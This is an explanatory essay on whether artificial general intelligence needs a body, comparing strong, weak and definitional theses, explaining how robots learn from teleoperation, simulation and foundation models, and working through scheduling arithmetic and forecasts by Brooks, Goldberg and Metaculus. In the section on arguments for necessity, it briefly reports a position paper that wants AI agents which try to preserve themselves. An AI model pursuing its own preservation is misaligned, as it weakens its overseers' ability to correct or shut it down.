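# If AGI needs a body, how long would that delay it?

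## What it means to say that AGI needs a body

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that would match people across the whole range of tasks. The best-known candidates for becoming AGI are large language models, which are neural networks that learn mainly from text, run in data centres and have no body. Some researchers think no machine will become generally intelligent until it has a body, or at least until it has learned by acting in some world and seeing what its actions do. If they are right, AGI could arrive later than progress in language models would suggest. How much later depends on the exact claim, and people who make it mean several different things.

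Embodiment means having a body that senses and acts in the physical world. A robot arm with a camera is embodied in this sense, unlike a chatbot. Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, also count engagement with a virtual environment, so a figure in a simulated house would qualify. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, reserve the word for presence in physical space and call other environments digital. The narrower definition suits a discussion of delay better, because a physical robot takes time and money to build, while anyone can copy a simulated one. Grounding is the connection between symbols and the things they stand for outside the system, such as the word "horse" and actual horses. A body that encounters horses would supply that connection, but researchers disagree about whether anything else can.

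Much of the case for a body goes back to Rodney Brooks, who built mobile robots at MIT. Earlier robots sensed a room, built an internal model of it, planned inside the model and only then moved, very slowly. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, described robots that had no such model and whose sensors drove their movements almost directly. He concluded that intelligence comes from the coupling of perception and action in a changing world. He considered a body critical because a machine needs one to demonstrate that it can cope with the real world, and because its internal symbols need physical contact with the world to have meaning.

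In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how symbols get their meaning. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would find that every entry leads only to more characters, never to a thing. His remedy was to tie a basic set of words to sensory experience and build the rest by combining them. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can pick out a zebra from the description "striped horse" alone. In a footnote, Harnad wrote that grounding is strictly a problem for models of the mind, not for AI in general. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) also points out that his target was symbolic AI, which works by explicit rules. Language models are neural networks, so applying his dictionary example to them requires a further argument.

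### Three theses

The strong thesis is that general intelligence can be learned only through a physical body. A household robot that spent years picking up cups, opening doors and falling over, and then built on this experience to learn law and accountancy, would fit the thesis. A program that matched people at everything without any such history would refute it. The thesis doesn't specify whose body has to do the learning. A model trained on recordings from a thousand robots, or on video from cameras that people wear, has learned from bodies without having one of its own. Such a model would pass the test on a lenient reading of the thesis but not on a strict one, and the two readings imply very different delays.

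The weak thesis is that general intelligence needs to learn by interacting with a consistent world, which may be simulated or digital. This idea is nearly as old as Brooks's papers. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to him, proposed operating systems and databases as places where an agent could act and learn, partly because experiments there cost much less than experiments with robots. Ma and Narayanan offer a modern example of an agent that has no body but acts in the world and gets feedback. Their imagined agent is a language model on a server that reads and writes files as its memory, writes its own tools and browses the internet. A person sets it the goal of earning a certain sum by a certain date and carries out small errands at its request, such as transferring money. The agent sells code fixes and simple software, checks which line of business earns the most, and does more of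 that.

Ma and Narayanan expect artificial intelligence to arise *first* from embodiment, because a rich and consistent simulated world is hard to build, and they allow that a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition. These concessions matter more for estimating when AGI will arrive than their main argument does, because someone can think a body is unnecessary in principle and still expect AGI to come sooner through robots.

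The definitional thesis holds that a system doesn't count as AGI until it can do physical work, however its developers trained it. Suppose a model learns only from text, video and simulation, and engineers then connect it to a robot, which cooks dinner in a kitchen it has never seen. The model meets the definitional thesis's requirement, and if it also matches people at everything else, it refutes the strong thesis.

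Writers do not always distinguish these claims. Tan and Jaiswal argue that AGI requires embodiment, which sounds like the strong thesis, but their definition of embodiment includes virtual worlds, so their claim about learning is closer to the weak thesis. Because there is no agreed test for AGI, recognizing it also depends on persuading people, and they believe that most discerning researchers will not be persuaded until an AI has operated a robot through long, uncontrolled trials in the real world. This is close to the definitional thesis, but it is also a prediction about researchers' opinions, which can change even if robots do not.

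### Definitions of AGI with and without physical work

Experiments can't settle the definitional thesis, because it depends on which definition of AGI one chooses, and the published definitions differ. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper takes ten broad abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, memory and visual processing, and weights them equally. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Motor skills and touch don't count towards the score, because the aim is to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". The closest skill on the list to a bodily one is moving a pointer, such as a virtual mouse, quickly and accurately.

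Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind draw the line in the same place in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). Of the levels they use to grade systems, they think "Competent AGI" best fits many older ideas of AGI. It requires a system to do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. They think physical ability makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for AGI. They add that a body might still be necessary for acquiring the knowledge of the world that some cognitive tasks demand. These views are consistent, since one can reject the definitional thesis and still accept the strong one.

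Even without a body, an AGI would still have to understand the physical world. Hendrycks and colleagues test common sense with questions such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. Tan and Jaiswal point out that a very similar question, about a glass cup, assumes gravity, a hard floor and ordinary glass. They doubt that words alone can truly test common sense, because the wording leaves out most of what makes the real situation difficult. If so, a written exam will overstate the common sense of a system that has only read about glass. Tests with images and video, which Hendrycks and colleagues also use, only partly meet this objection, since the system still does not have to act.

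Economic definitions of AGI tend to require a body. OpenAI's charter speaks of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and whether that includes physical work depends largely on how much "most" covers. Morris and colleagues note that the phrase might imply robotics, but they doubt that OpenAI meant it that way. A stricter definition requires AI that can perform nearly all valuable tasks at no more than the cost of a human worker. This almost certainly includes physical work, since nurses, electricians, cooks and cleaners do a large share of the world's valuable work. To meet this definition, a system must be able to control a capable body that costs no more to run than the human worker does.

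Other definitions explicitly include a physical task. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, has five tests, one of which is to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. This resembles Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's "coffee test", in which a machine must enter an average American home and make coffee. One of the long-running questions on general AI at the forecasting site Metaculus includes assembling a model car among its criteria.

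*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) calls the choice between these definitions value-laden. Physical tasks seem no harder to turn into tests than mental ones, so leaving them out ranks the mental above the physical. Morris and colleagues observe that physical abilities lag behind the rest, but that is a poor reason to leave them out of a definition. Some roboticists now use a separate name for their goal. *Physical AI* (2026) calls it "physical AGI", meaning a system that acts effectively across tasks, surroundings and bodies, and that picks up new skills without a redesign for each task. The extra adjective suggests that many people now take plain "AGI" to mean a system that could do desk work.

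The choice of definition can change the date of AGI. Morris and colleagues would count a system as AGI if it could do every desk job as well as a skilled adult, even if it could not load a dishwasher. Anyone who requires AGI to do nearly all valuable tasks would not, and would count the years until robots can do the physical tasks too as a delay, even though both sides agree on what the system can do.

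### How a robot learns

Robot controllers and language models learn by much the same arithmetic, but from different kinds of examples. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains that developers give the model an input, compare its output with the correct one, and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the difference. For a language model, an example is a passage of text with its continuation hidden, which the model has to predict. One passage yields many examples because it can be cut at any point. For a robot, an example is usually a moment from a recording of a task.

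*Data Assessment for Embodied Intelligence* (2025) lists what several robot datasets record at each step. In one of them, each step includes two colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, one from a main camera and one from a camera on the wrist. It also includes six joint angles, six joint velocities, how far the gripper is open, the position and orientation of the robot's hand, and an instruction in ordinary language. To train a controller, developers also need the action the robot took at that step, because the controller must learn to produce such actions.

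The most direct way to get these recordings is teleoperation. A person steers the robot through folding a shirt or pouring water while a computer logs the images, the joint positions and the movements. The model then receives the readings from one instant and predicts what the operator did next. This is behavioural cloning, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents as plain supervised learning: a mapping from an expert's states to the expert's actions. In its simplest form, training looks for the parameters θ that make this sum as small as possible:

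Σₜ ‖ π_θ(oₜ, ℓ) − aₜ ‖²

Here oₜ stands for the camera images and joint readings at step t, ℓ for the instruction, aₜ for the operator's action, and π_θ(oₜ, ℓ) for the action the model proposes. The sum doesn't measure whether the shirt got folded. The model is trained to copy the operator's actions, including mistakes. An alternative, inverse reinforcement learning, estimates the operator's goal from the demonstrations. According to the textbook, this can produce skills that carry over better to new situations.

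Teleoperated recordings suit the robot well because they come from that same robot, but they are expensive. Potter points out that every recording ties up a robot and a person, and that operators often cannot feel what the gripper is touching. As he understands it, only a fraction of the resulting data is useful for training.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a demonstrator. The robot tries an action and receives a score, and training makes higher-scoring actions more likely. People have to write the scoring rule, but they don't have to specify the correct behaviour beforehand. Real robots are slow and they break, so much of this trial and error takes place in a physics simulator, where many copies of the robot can practise at once. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adds that simulators also supply information hard to measure on a real machine, such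 as exact points of contact. But simulators only approximate physics, and a skill that works in simulation often works less well on the physical robot. Roboticists call this loss the sim-to-real gap, and *A roadmap for AI in robotics* (2025) still lists it as a challenge despite great progress in simulators.

The approach closest to language models is the robot foundation model, a large model that developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to control robots on particular tasks. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) describes one example, LingBot-VA 2.0. Its developers first used web-scale collections to train it to generate images from text and then video from text, which taught it a good deal about how things look and move. Finally, they trained it on thousands of hours of robot recordings. They cut these into short clips and used a language model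 to write an instruction for each.

That preparation is necessary because robot datasets are harder to combine than web pages. *GreenWAM* (2026), whose training data span 20 main families of two-armed robots, reports that datasets differ in frame rate, camera layout, the meaning of the state readings and where one task ends and the next begins. Yet every example must match the robot's motion to the video and words from the same interval. Ye and colleagues reviewed many such training recipes and found that early ones relied mostly on real-robot recordings, while recent ones also use simulation, film of people at work and general web data. A robot trained on this mix learns part of what it knows about cups from other people's pictures of them, and here the vagueness in the strong thesis starts to matter.

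Text required no comparable effort, because people had been writing to one another online for decades for their own reasons, and developers could collect what they wrote. Potter puts the training text of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, at about 300 billion tokens, or fragments of words. Text also supplies the answers a model is trained to predict, since the next word is already on the page. When a woman folds a shirt, by contrast, nothing records the angles of her elbows or the pressure of her fingers. A video shows the cloth and her hands but not the forces, and a robot with a two-fingered gripper could not copy her hands exactly even if it had every measurement.

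Roboticists have to produce most of their data deliberately. According to Ye and colleagues, each hour on a real robot requires hardware, an operator and a reset. A reset means returning the objects to their starting state, for example by unfolding a shirt and putting it back. According to *MemoryVLA* (2025), a fleet of robots took 17 months to gather Google's RT-1 collection, which has roughly 130,000 episodes across some 700 tasks.

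## Why a necessary condition does not fix a date

GPT-3 needed a huge amount of text, but this requirement caused little delay because the text was already online. Robot experience is much scarcer, but we can't infer a date from its scarcity today either. To get from "AGI needs a body" to "AGI will come late", someone has to estimate what kind of experience a machine needs, how much it needs, and how long that experience will take to collect.

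Many published arguments stop before that point. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) hypothesises that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient, because the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies, and because the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees is continuous with our own. This is evidence about where intelligence has come from so far, and it fits very different timescales. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first animals to people, while a child takes about twenty years to grow up. The evidence doesn't show which of these is the better guide to how long engineers would need, or whether either is a useful guide.

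The Gradient's 2025 essay *AGI is Not Multimodal* argues that gluing together models of text, images and other data is "sure to fail in the near term", and that researchers should start from embodiment. This argument rules out early success by the multimodal approach but leaves open how long the embodied approach would take.

In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) lists 23 structural constraints on general intelligence, including symbol grounding, and argues that progress on one is not progress on the rest. He concludes that there is further to go than the scaling hypothesis implies, the idea that bigger models with more data and computing power will approach general intelligence. But the number of constraints doesn't determine how long it will take to resolve them. If different teams work on all 23 at once, the whole job takes as long as the slowest one, and Bakshi allows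 that architectures already under development may resolve some of them.

### The premises that carry the date

The step from a bodily requirement to a late AGI needs five more premises:

1. AGI needs a kind of experience that nobody has yet recorded in bulk.
2. It needs a large amount of that experience.
3. Robots, or whatever else provides the experience, will provide it slowly.
4. Nothing cheaper can take its place.
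5. AI that falls short of AGI will not speed up the supply by much.

Someone who rejects any one of these can accept that AGI needs a body and still expect it soon.

People who agree that AGI needs a body still disagree about what kind of experience it needs. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, holds that agents acquire knowledge and skills by exploring, handling things and getting feedback, "rather than passive data ingestion". On that view, the video already online doesn't count, because the learner chose none of the actions in it. Gopalakrishnan (2022), in *Embodiment is indispensable for AGI*, would count a model as embodied if it learned from teleoperated robots, but not if it learned from film of people. Gopalakrishnan calls this distinction "purely subjective", but it makes a large difference to the date, because developers can reuse robot recordings for every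 later model. If each learner had to act for itself, every new model would have to start again.

Nobody knows how much experience AGI would need, but a mistake about the amount matters less if the supply is growing. At a constant rate, a requirement ten times as large takes ten times as long to meet. If the supply doubles every year, it takes only a little over three more years.

Forecasters have already done this kind of calculation for computing power. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "Biological Anchors" model, which estimates the brain's computing capacity and projects when machines will have as much. Her median date for AGI was about 2050. Computing and algorithms then improved faster than she had assumed, and analyses using newer trends put the date around 2030. Sarma and colleagues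 warn that modest changes to the biological estimates can also move the date by decades, and that the model assumes the link between brain-sized computing and AGI. A similar model for bodily experience would have the same weaknesses, and it would have no obvious starting estimate comparable to the brain's computing capacity.

The rate depends on more than the number of robots. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) ties the speed of future advances to good training data and to how well developers combine foundation models, simulation and an understanding of the physical world. Some physical processes also limit how fast a robot can learn. A robot learning to bake has to wait for the dough to rise, however fast its processor is. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which covers growth beyond AGI to superintelligence, calls this kind of limit the "Embodied Bottleneck". It lists the bottleneck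 among the things researchers still need to model, so the concept can't yet support an estimate of the delay in years.

Whether a simpler substitute for a body would be enough depends partly on principle and partly on engineering. Ma and Narayanan call the limited richness of digital environments a practical constraint rather than a theoretical one, but practical constraints still cause delays.

There is already some evidence that AI can speed up the supply of robot training data. In *Agentic Scaling of Embodied Tasks in Simulation for Synthetic Data Collection* (2026), AI agents built robot tasks inside a simulator and saved 16,450 of them over roughly four days, at about 167 an hour. But something still has to carry out each task successfully before there is a recording to learn from, and failures while building the tasks were a major source of lost output.

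Only AI that exists before AGI can help in this way. An author of the 2023 forum post *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* argued that nobody can count on an AGI to build the computing resources it needs in order to exist. Earlier AI might help, but the author's experience with it gave little reason to expect explosive growth in the construction of chip factories and power plants. The same logic applies to robots. This judgement of earlier AI is more than three years old, but factories are harder to speed up than simulated exercises.

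### Parallel and serial timing

The delay depends on what else AGI needs, the order in which the work is done, and when bodily experience will be ready, so even a good estimate of that date alone isn't enough to calculate the delay. The formulas here are ordinary scheduling arithmetic worked out for this question, not taken from a published forecast, and the dates in the examples are invented.

Let T_other be the date when everything else AGI needs is ready, and T_body the date when some system has had enough bodily experience. If both kinds of work go on at the same time, AGI arrives at the later date:

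T_AGI = max(T_body, T_other)

Implied delay = max(0, T_body − T_other)

Suppose everything else AGI needs is ready in 2032. If bodily learning finishes in 2030, the delay is zero, even though AGI required it. If it finishes in 2037, the delay is five years.

If bodily learning takes L years and can start only when the rest of the work is done, it delays AGI by L years. If it can start earlier, at date S, the delay is max(0, S + L − T_other), where T_other is the date the rest is done. For example, if the rest is done in 2032 and bodily learning takes seven years, starting it in 2027 delays AGI by two years, to 2034, while starting it in 2032 delays AGI by seven, to 2039.

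A machine might instead have to learn about the physical world first and build its understanding of law or accountancy on top of that, in which case a language model's head start would be of little use. A robot that finished its bodily learning in 2030 and then needed four more years to learn everything else would arrive in 2034, two years late, even though it finished its bodily learning before 2032. Much of this extra time might disappear if the robot could read existing text as quickly as language models do.

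Uncertainty tends to lengthen the expected delay, because an early finish on the bodily side can't cancel out a late one. Suppose everything else will be ready in 2032, and bodily learning is equally likely to finish in 2028 or 2036. The delay is then either zero or four years, which averages two years. Comparing the average dates would show no delay, because both are 2032.

### Which timing each thesis suggests

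Under the strong thesis, robot learning and language model development would by default proceed in parallel, since both are already under way. The work becomes serial if a single machine has to gather long experience of its own after researchers have worked out how it should learn. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), the paper behind the forum post, gives the clearest version of that case. If an AGI must learn in real time, as a person does, then algorithms ready in 2043 would produce a working AGI only in 2073. The paper names three ways to avoid the wait: simulation, large collections of recorded experience, and many learners working in parallel.

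A commenter on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* replied that parallel learning is already the overwhelmingly dominant practice, and that the paper hadn't explained why it might fail. This is a strong reply for robots that pool their recordings. A thousand of them running continuously would log thirty robot-years in eleven days. The reply is weaker when a robot has to follow a long sequence of events to learn something. A thousand robots that each tend a garden for eleven days will learn a lot about watering, but none will learn whether its plants survive the winter.

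The weak thesis also suggests that developers can work in parallel, training agents on software and in simulators without waiting for robots, and much of this work is already under way. Someone can hold a view like this and still expect AGI fairly soon. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, considers language models incapable of human-level intelligence because they lack world models, sensory grounding and the capacity to plan. Yet Sarma and colleagues report that in 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he said human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", while allowing that it could take much longer.

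The definitional thesis comes closest to the serial case, because an AI might first master desk work and only then learn the physical tasks that the definition demands. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* expects physical automation to start later and go more slowly than the automation of AI research. It guesses that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms. But robotics is also advancing in the meantime, and an AI that can do desk work may learn to control robots quickly. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* compares it to a person operating an unfamiliar machine, who is passable within hours and proficient within months. If that is right, most of the delay would come from making robots or proving them reliable, rather than from teaching the AI to use them.

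In late October 2025, Metaculus forecasters' combined estimate for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) was October 2027. On the same day, the estimate was June 2033 for *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which has stricter criteria, including a robotics test. The gap of five years and eight months does not measure the delay from needing a body, because the two questions differ in other ways too. By early December 2026, the estimate for the stricter question had moved earlier, to April 2030.

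A survey of AI researchers shows an even larger gap, with a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The earlier milestone includes physical tasks, so a missing body can't account for the 69 years between them. Sarma and colleagues point out that full automation also requires the economy to adopt the machines, and that the wording of the question alone can shift such answers a great deal.

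### Two conditions, one date

Suppose AGI needs enough bodily experience and also some advance in reasoning, and each has a 50% chance of being ready by 2032. (These numbers are invented too.) If the two are independent, the chance that both are ready is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If they always arrive together, it is 50%, and the bodily requirement costs nothing. Cases in between follow the rule

P(both) = P(reasoning) × P(body, given reasoning)

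so if success in reasoning would raise the chance of bodily success to 80%, the chance of both is 40%. Independence also pushes back the date by which AGI is as likely as not. That date is no longer 2032 but the year when each condition reaches about 71%, since 0.71 × 0.71 is roughly 0.5.

Capable robots and the rest of AGI will probably arrive closer together than they would if their progress were independent. The same kinds of chips train language models and robot models, so cheaper computing brings both forward. Investors who expect AGI soon have a reason to fund both, and a crash would hurt both. Robot foundation models start from networks already trained on web images and video, so better ways to train those networks are likely to improve robots too. If AI is excellent at everything else by 2032, computing will probably have been plentiful and training methods good, so robots will probably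 have done well too.

Progress in robotics is only partly linked to progress in AI, because gearboxes, hands and human operators have their own suppliers and costs, which a better language model doesn't immediately change. The two fields can also compete for the same chips and engineers, and strong enough competition would push the chance of both below 25%. Shared causes seem to have a larger effect than competition, but nobody has a reliable figure for the correlation.

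In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about forecasting and AI risk, gives a well-known example of what happens when someone ignores such links. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, for a total chance of about 2%. By Yudkowsky's account, Trump had passed four of them when prediction markets put his chance of winning at 74%. With two stages left, Silver's method would have given 25%. Whatever had carried Trump through the early stages was likely to help him in the later ones. Yudkowsky adds that people often overlook other routes to the same outcome and prefer middling probabilities, which produce a tiny number when many are multiplied.

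Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied the probabilities of ten steps, including a 60% chance of good enough robots given AGI, to reach their figure of 0.4% for transformative AGI by 2043. They used conditional probabilities, which is the right method in principle. The hard part is imagining a world in which the earlier steps have succeeded and revising the later probabilities far enough. Some readers object to calling it a fallacy to multiply stages like this. One comment under Yudkowsky's post quotes a participant in a forecasting tournament who recalled that the best forecasters broke events into stages all the time. Multiplying is fine if the forecaster has thought about how the stages depend on each other.

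### The three theses compared

The table applies the five premises and the timing rules to each thesis. Its entries are judgements drawn from the reasoning above, not published estimates.

| | Strong thesis | Weak thesis | Definitional thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone must supply | Experience of acting through a physical body | Experience of acting in a consistent world and seeing the results | Robots that can do the physical tasks in the chosen definition |
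| What could supply it | Robots; on a lenient reading, also recordings from other robots or from cameras that people wear | Software, simulators, the internet or robots | Better robot control, and factories that make capable robots |
| Likely timing | Parallel, unless each learner needs a long history of its own | Parallel, and already under way | Partly serial |
| Premise that carries the delay | Nothing cheaper can replace physical experience | Digital worlds are too thin, and richer ones take long to build | Robots improve slowly even when the AI that controls them is capable |
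| Delay near zero if | Pooled robot experience is enough, and fleets gather it before the other work is done | Existing software and simulators are rich enough | The definition asks for a few simple tasks, and robots can do them by the time AI masters desk work |
| Delay of several decades if | Each learner must spend decades in real time after the algorithms are ready | AGI needs a faithful simulation of physical and social life that nobody knows how to build | The definition asks for nearly all physical work at human cost, and hardware lags far behind |

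Each thesis is compatible with a delay of almost zero or of several decades, so knowing which thesis someone holds is not enough to predict their date for AGI. For example, someone who holds the strong thesis but thinks pooled robot data is enough may expect AGI sooner than someone who holds the weak thesis but thinks good enough simulators are decades away.

### A short delay would not refute the thesis

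The opposite mistake is to treat a short delay as evidence that AGI doesn't need a body. Suppose robot fleets gather enough experience by 2029 and everything else is ready in 2032. The delay is zero, but if the strong thesis is true, a laboratory that skipped the robot data would still fall short in 2032, while a rival that used it would succeed.

A reader of *Embodiment is indispensable for AGI* commented that language models had progressed much further and faster than supporters of embodiment expected. That is a good reason to distrust those supporters' timing, but a weaker reason to reject the requirement itself, because models can improve quickly for years and still lack something that only a body provides. The case for the requirement does weaken, though, each time a model without a body acquires an ability that supposedly needed one.

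Someone arguing for a short delay can also list so many shortcuts that one of them seems bound to work. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns about this reasoning. Suppose four substitutes for robot experience (web video, film from cameras that people wear, AI-generated video and written descriptions) each have a 20% chance of being good enough. If the chances are independent, there is a 59% chance that at least one works. But none of the four directly records how hard a hand presses on an object. If that is what a machine most needs to learn, all four fail for the same reason, and the chance that at least one works could be close to 20%.

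## The view that a body is required and the wait will be long

If general intelligence depends on physical experience such as touch, and robots will be slow to gather it, there is a reason to expect AGI late. These two claims usually come from different people. Those who argue that AGI needs a body seldom say when a good enough one will exist, and the roboticists who do put dates on capable robots seldom claim that AGI requires them.

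### The arguments for necessity

Tan and Jaiswal concede that AI has matched people at many intellectual tasks without a body, but they claim that general intelligence as a whole will not emerge without one. One of their arguments is that a system planning a route through a building has to know which routes are feasible, which depends on how low the ceilings are, how much weight the floor can bear and what sort of body has to get through. They argue against leaving such details to robotics and having an AGI do only the abstract planning, because one could strip away vision and language in the same way, until AGI meant nothing but abstract reasoning. Early AI researchers spent decades on programs that worked with abstractions, and Tan and Jaiswal think those abstractions removed the hard part of the problem.

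The route example shows that a planner needs facts about bodies, but not that it must have a body to get them. An architect who has never used a wheelchair can use measurements and advice from wheelchair users to design a building for them.

Tan and Jaiswal also argue that a body is necessary because words leave too much unsaid. They say that any explanation of how someone knows a banana is ripe enough to eat finally rests on other people having eaten bananas of that colour without harm. This does trace the knowledge back to a body, but people can learn from someone else's experience, as they do when they learn that death cap mushrooms are deadly without eating one.

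Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *Position*, call for embodied AI as the necessary next step towards AGI. A language model trains on a fixed collection of text that engineers have chosen. Afterwards, they say, it can't properly revise what it knows from experience or seek information it lacks. They also think language models make things up because they don't care about the truth. They want agents that try to preserve themselves, and expect such agents to learn the value of truth by living in the world.

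Their main experimental evidence is a 1963 study by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who placed pairs of kittens on a carousel. One kitten in each pair controlled the carousel by moving, while the other only rode, so both saw the same things. Only the active kitten developed normal vision. If machines are like kittens in this respect, watching film of people acting is a poor substitute for acting, and each machine needs its own experience. That would make bodily experience very expensive to provide. But the experiment tested only one sense, in animals whose brains were still developing, and neural networks have since learned to recognise objects from still photographs.

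Paolo and colleagues count any system as embodied if it perceives its surroundings, acts on them and learns from the result. One of their examples is an intelligent router that adapts to the traffic on a telecommunications network. They expect developers to put less effort into collecting data and more into building simulators, and they don't themselves conclude that the wait will be long. Their claim is the weak thesis, under which a shortage of good robots would not necessarily delay AGI.

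*NeuroAI and Beyond*, which came out of an August 2025 workshop, also allows for simulated bodies. It requires a system to sense and act in a continuous loop with its environment and to keep an identity over time. It hypothesises that embodiment is necessary, and suggests that embodiment may turn the "simulated" general intelligence that language models may already show into "actual" general intelligence. If the two kinds performed equally well at every task, though, the difference would not affect when AGI arrives under a definition based on performance. The paper's discussion of embodiment recommends starting now and suggests that parts of the work may need collaborations as large as those in particle physics, but it doesn't estimate when the work would produce AGI.

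### Why capable robots may take decades

The best-known argument that robots will develop slowly comes from Brooks, who has founded several robot companies since his early work at MIT. One sold thousands of robots with human-like upper bodies. His current company makes wheeled robots for warehouses, so he has a commercial interest in the argument as well as long experience with robots.

In September 2025 Brooks published *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. It mainly criticizes companies, such as Figure and Tesla, that film people working with their hands and train humanoid robots to reproduce the movements. Brooks argues that film leaves out most of what a hand relies on. The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. The four kinds of receptor differ in how quickly they adapt to pressure and how large an area they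 cover. Muscles and tendons also have sensors for stretch and force.

He illustrates the point with two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips but not the rest of her hand. She fails several times to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it the right way round and takes four times as long.

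Learning from huge amounts of data has already worked for speech, images and text, as supporters of the video approach can point out. Brooks thinks it worked because people already had good ways of capturing all three. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a voice signal a listener needs to understand it. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

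Brooks also thinks companies are teaching robots the wrong thing. The usual controller turns current sensor readings directly into the next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. In January 2026 he wrote that he was confident both points would hold for at least the next ten years. He was less sure about his suggestion that learning might be the wrong approach altogether.

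Brooks's argument about touch is narrower than his essay's title suggests. A reader pointed out in the comments that the woman in the video had learned to handle matches with full feeling in her fingers, and that a machine that never had it might learn to use other signals. The reader proposed infrared, ultrasound and several other kinds of sensor. Brooks replied that he had nothing against those and was arguing only that ordinary cameras would not be enough. Much of his criticism would therefore not apply to a company that added good touch sensors. Researchers at MIT have collected touch data with a glove that holds a robot hand about ten centimetres from the wearer's own. The robot hand copies the movements of the wearer's fingers, and its sensors record what it touches.

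Even so, Brooks expects the remaining research to take years, solid laboratory demonstrations to take more, and useful products more again. In the essay he put the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity more than ten years away. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he predicted that the dexterity of robots in actual use would "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", though it might improve markedly from its present level. In mid-2026 he reviewed the forecasts he had first published in 2018, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, and these were among the dates he left standing:

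| What Brooks predicts | When |
|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | No earlier than 2030, and by 2040 |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home is on sale | No earlier than 2030 as an expensive product, or 2035 as an affordable one |
| An AI system has an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 |
| A robot seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 |
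| A robot understands people's existence as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 |

Most of these forecasts give an earliest date, so they can be wrong only if a robot arrives before it. Brooks grades them himself, and so far he thinks he was a little too optimistic. If his two forecasts about hands refer to the same level of skill, he expects good robot hands between 2036 and 2040, and he wrote "I hope!" beside 2040.

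Brooks gives a general reason for such long waits in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, from August 2026. New research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations. Software then typically takes twenty years or more to spread widely, and hardware takes longer. Brooks first saw a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway in 1987. Nearly forty years later, Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, has permission to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars. When a reader suggested that AI might be shortening these cycles, Brooks replied that people in every earlier case had also believed their time was different.

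His reply doesn't settle whether AI will speed up robotics, because we can't tell from the pace of earlier technologies what much better AI would do. And much of the wait he describes comes after the technology works. A laboratory could learn what it needed from a few thousand robots long before robots were common in homes. Slow adoption would delay AGI only if the learning required a very large fleet, or if AGI by definition had to do physical work throughout the economy.

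Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, expects a similar wait. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he said that humanoids able to perform surgery or serve as butlers may well come, but not in two, five "or even 10 years". His main reason is that robots lack dexterity. He says none can pick up a wine glass or change a light bulb as people do. He also estimates that robots are 100,000 years of data behind language models. He said nothing about AGI waiting for robots. He expects routine form-filling jobs to become more automated while plumbers' and electricians' jobs stay safe for a long time, which suggests that he sees progress in AI software as separate from progress in robotics.

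Not all roboticists accept these timescales. The Star's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* (2025) quotes Chris Paxton, an AI and robotics researcher, as disagreeing with Brooks's essay.

### The premise that joins the two claims

To get a late date for AGI from these arguments, someone has to add a premise: general intelligence depends on experience that only a physical body with something close to human dexterity can provide. Suppose that is true, that good hands arrive in 2040, and that robots then need five years of practice with them. If everything else AGI needs is ready in 2032, AGI comes in 2045, thirteen years late. (The 2032 and the five years are invented.)

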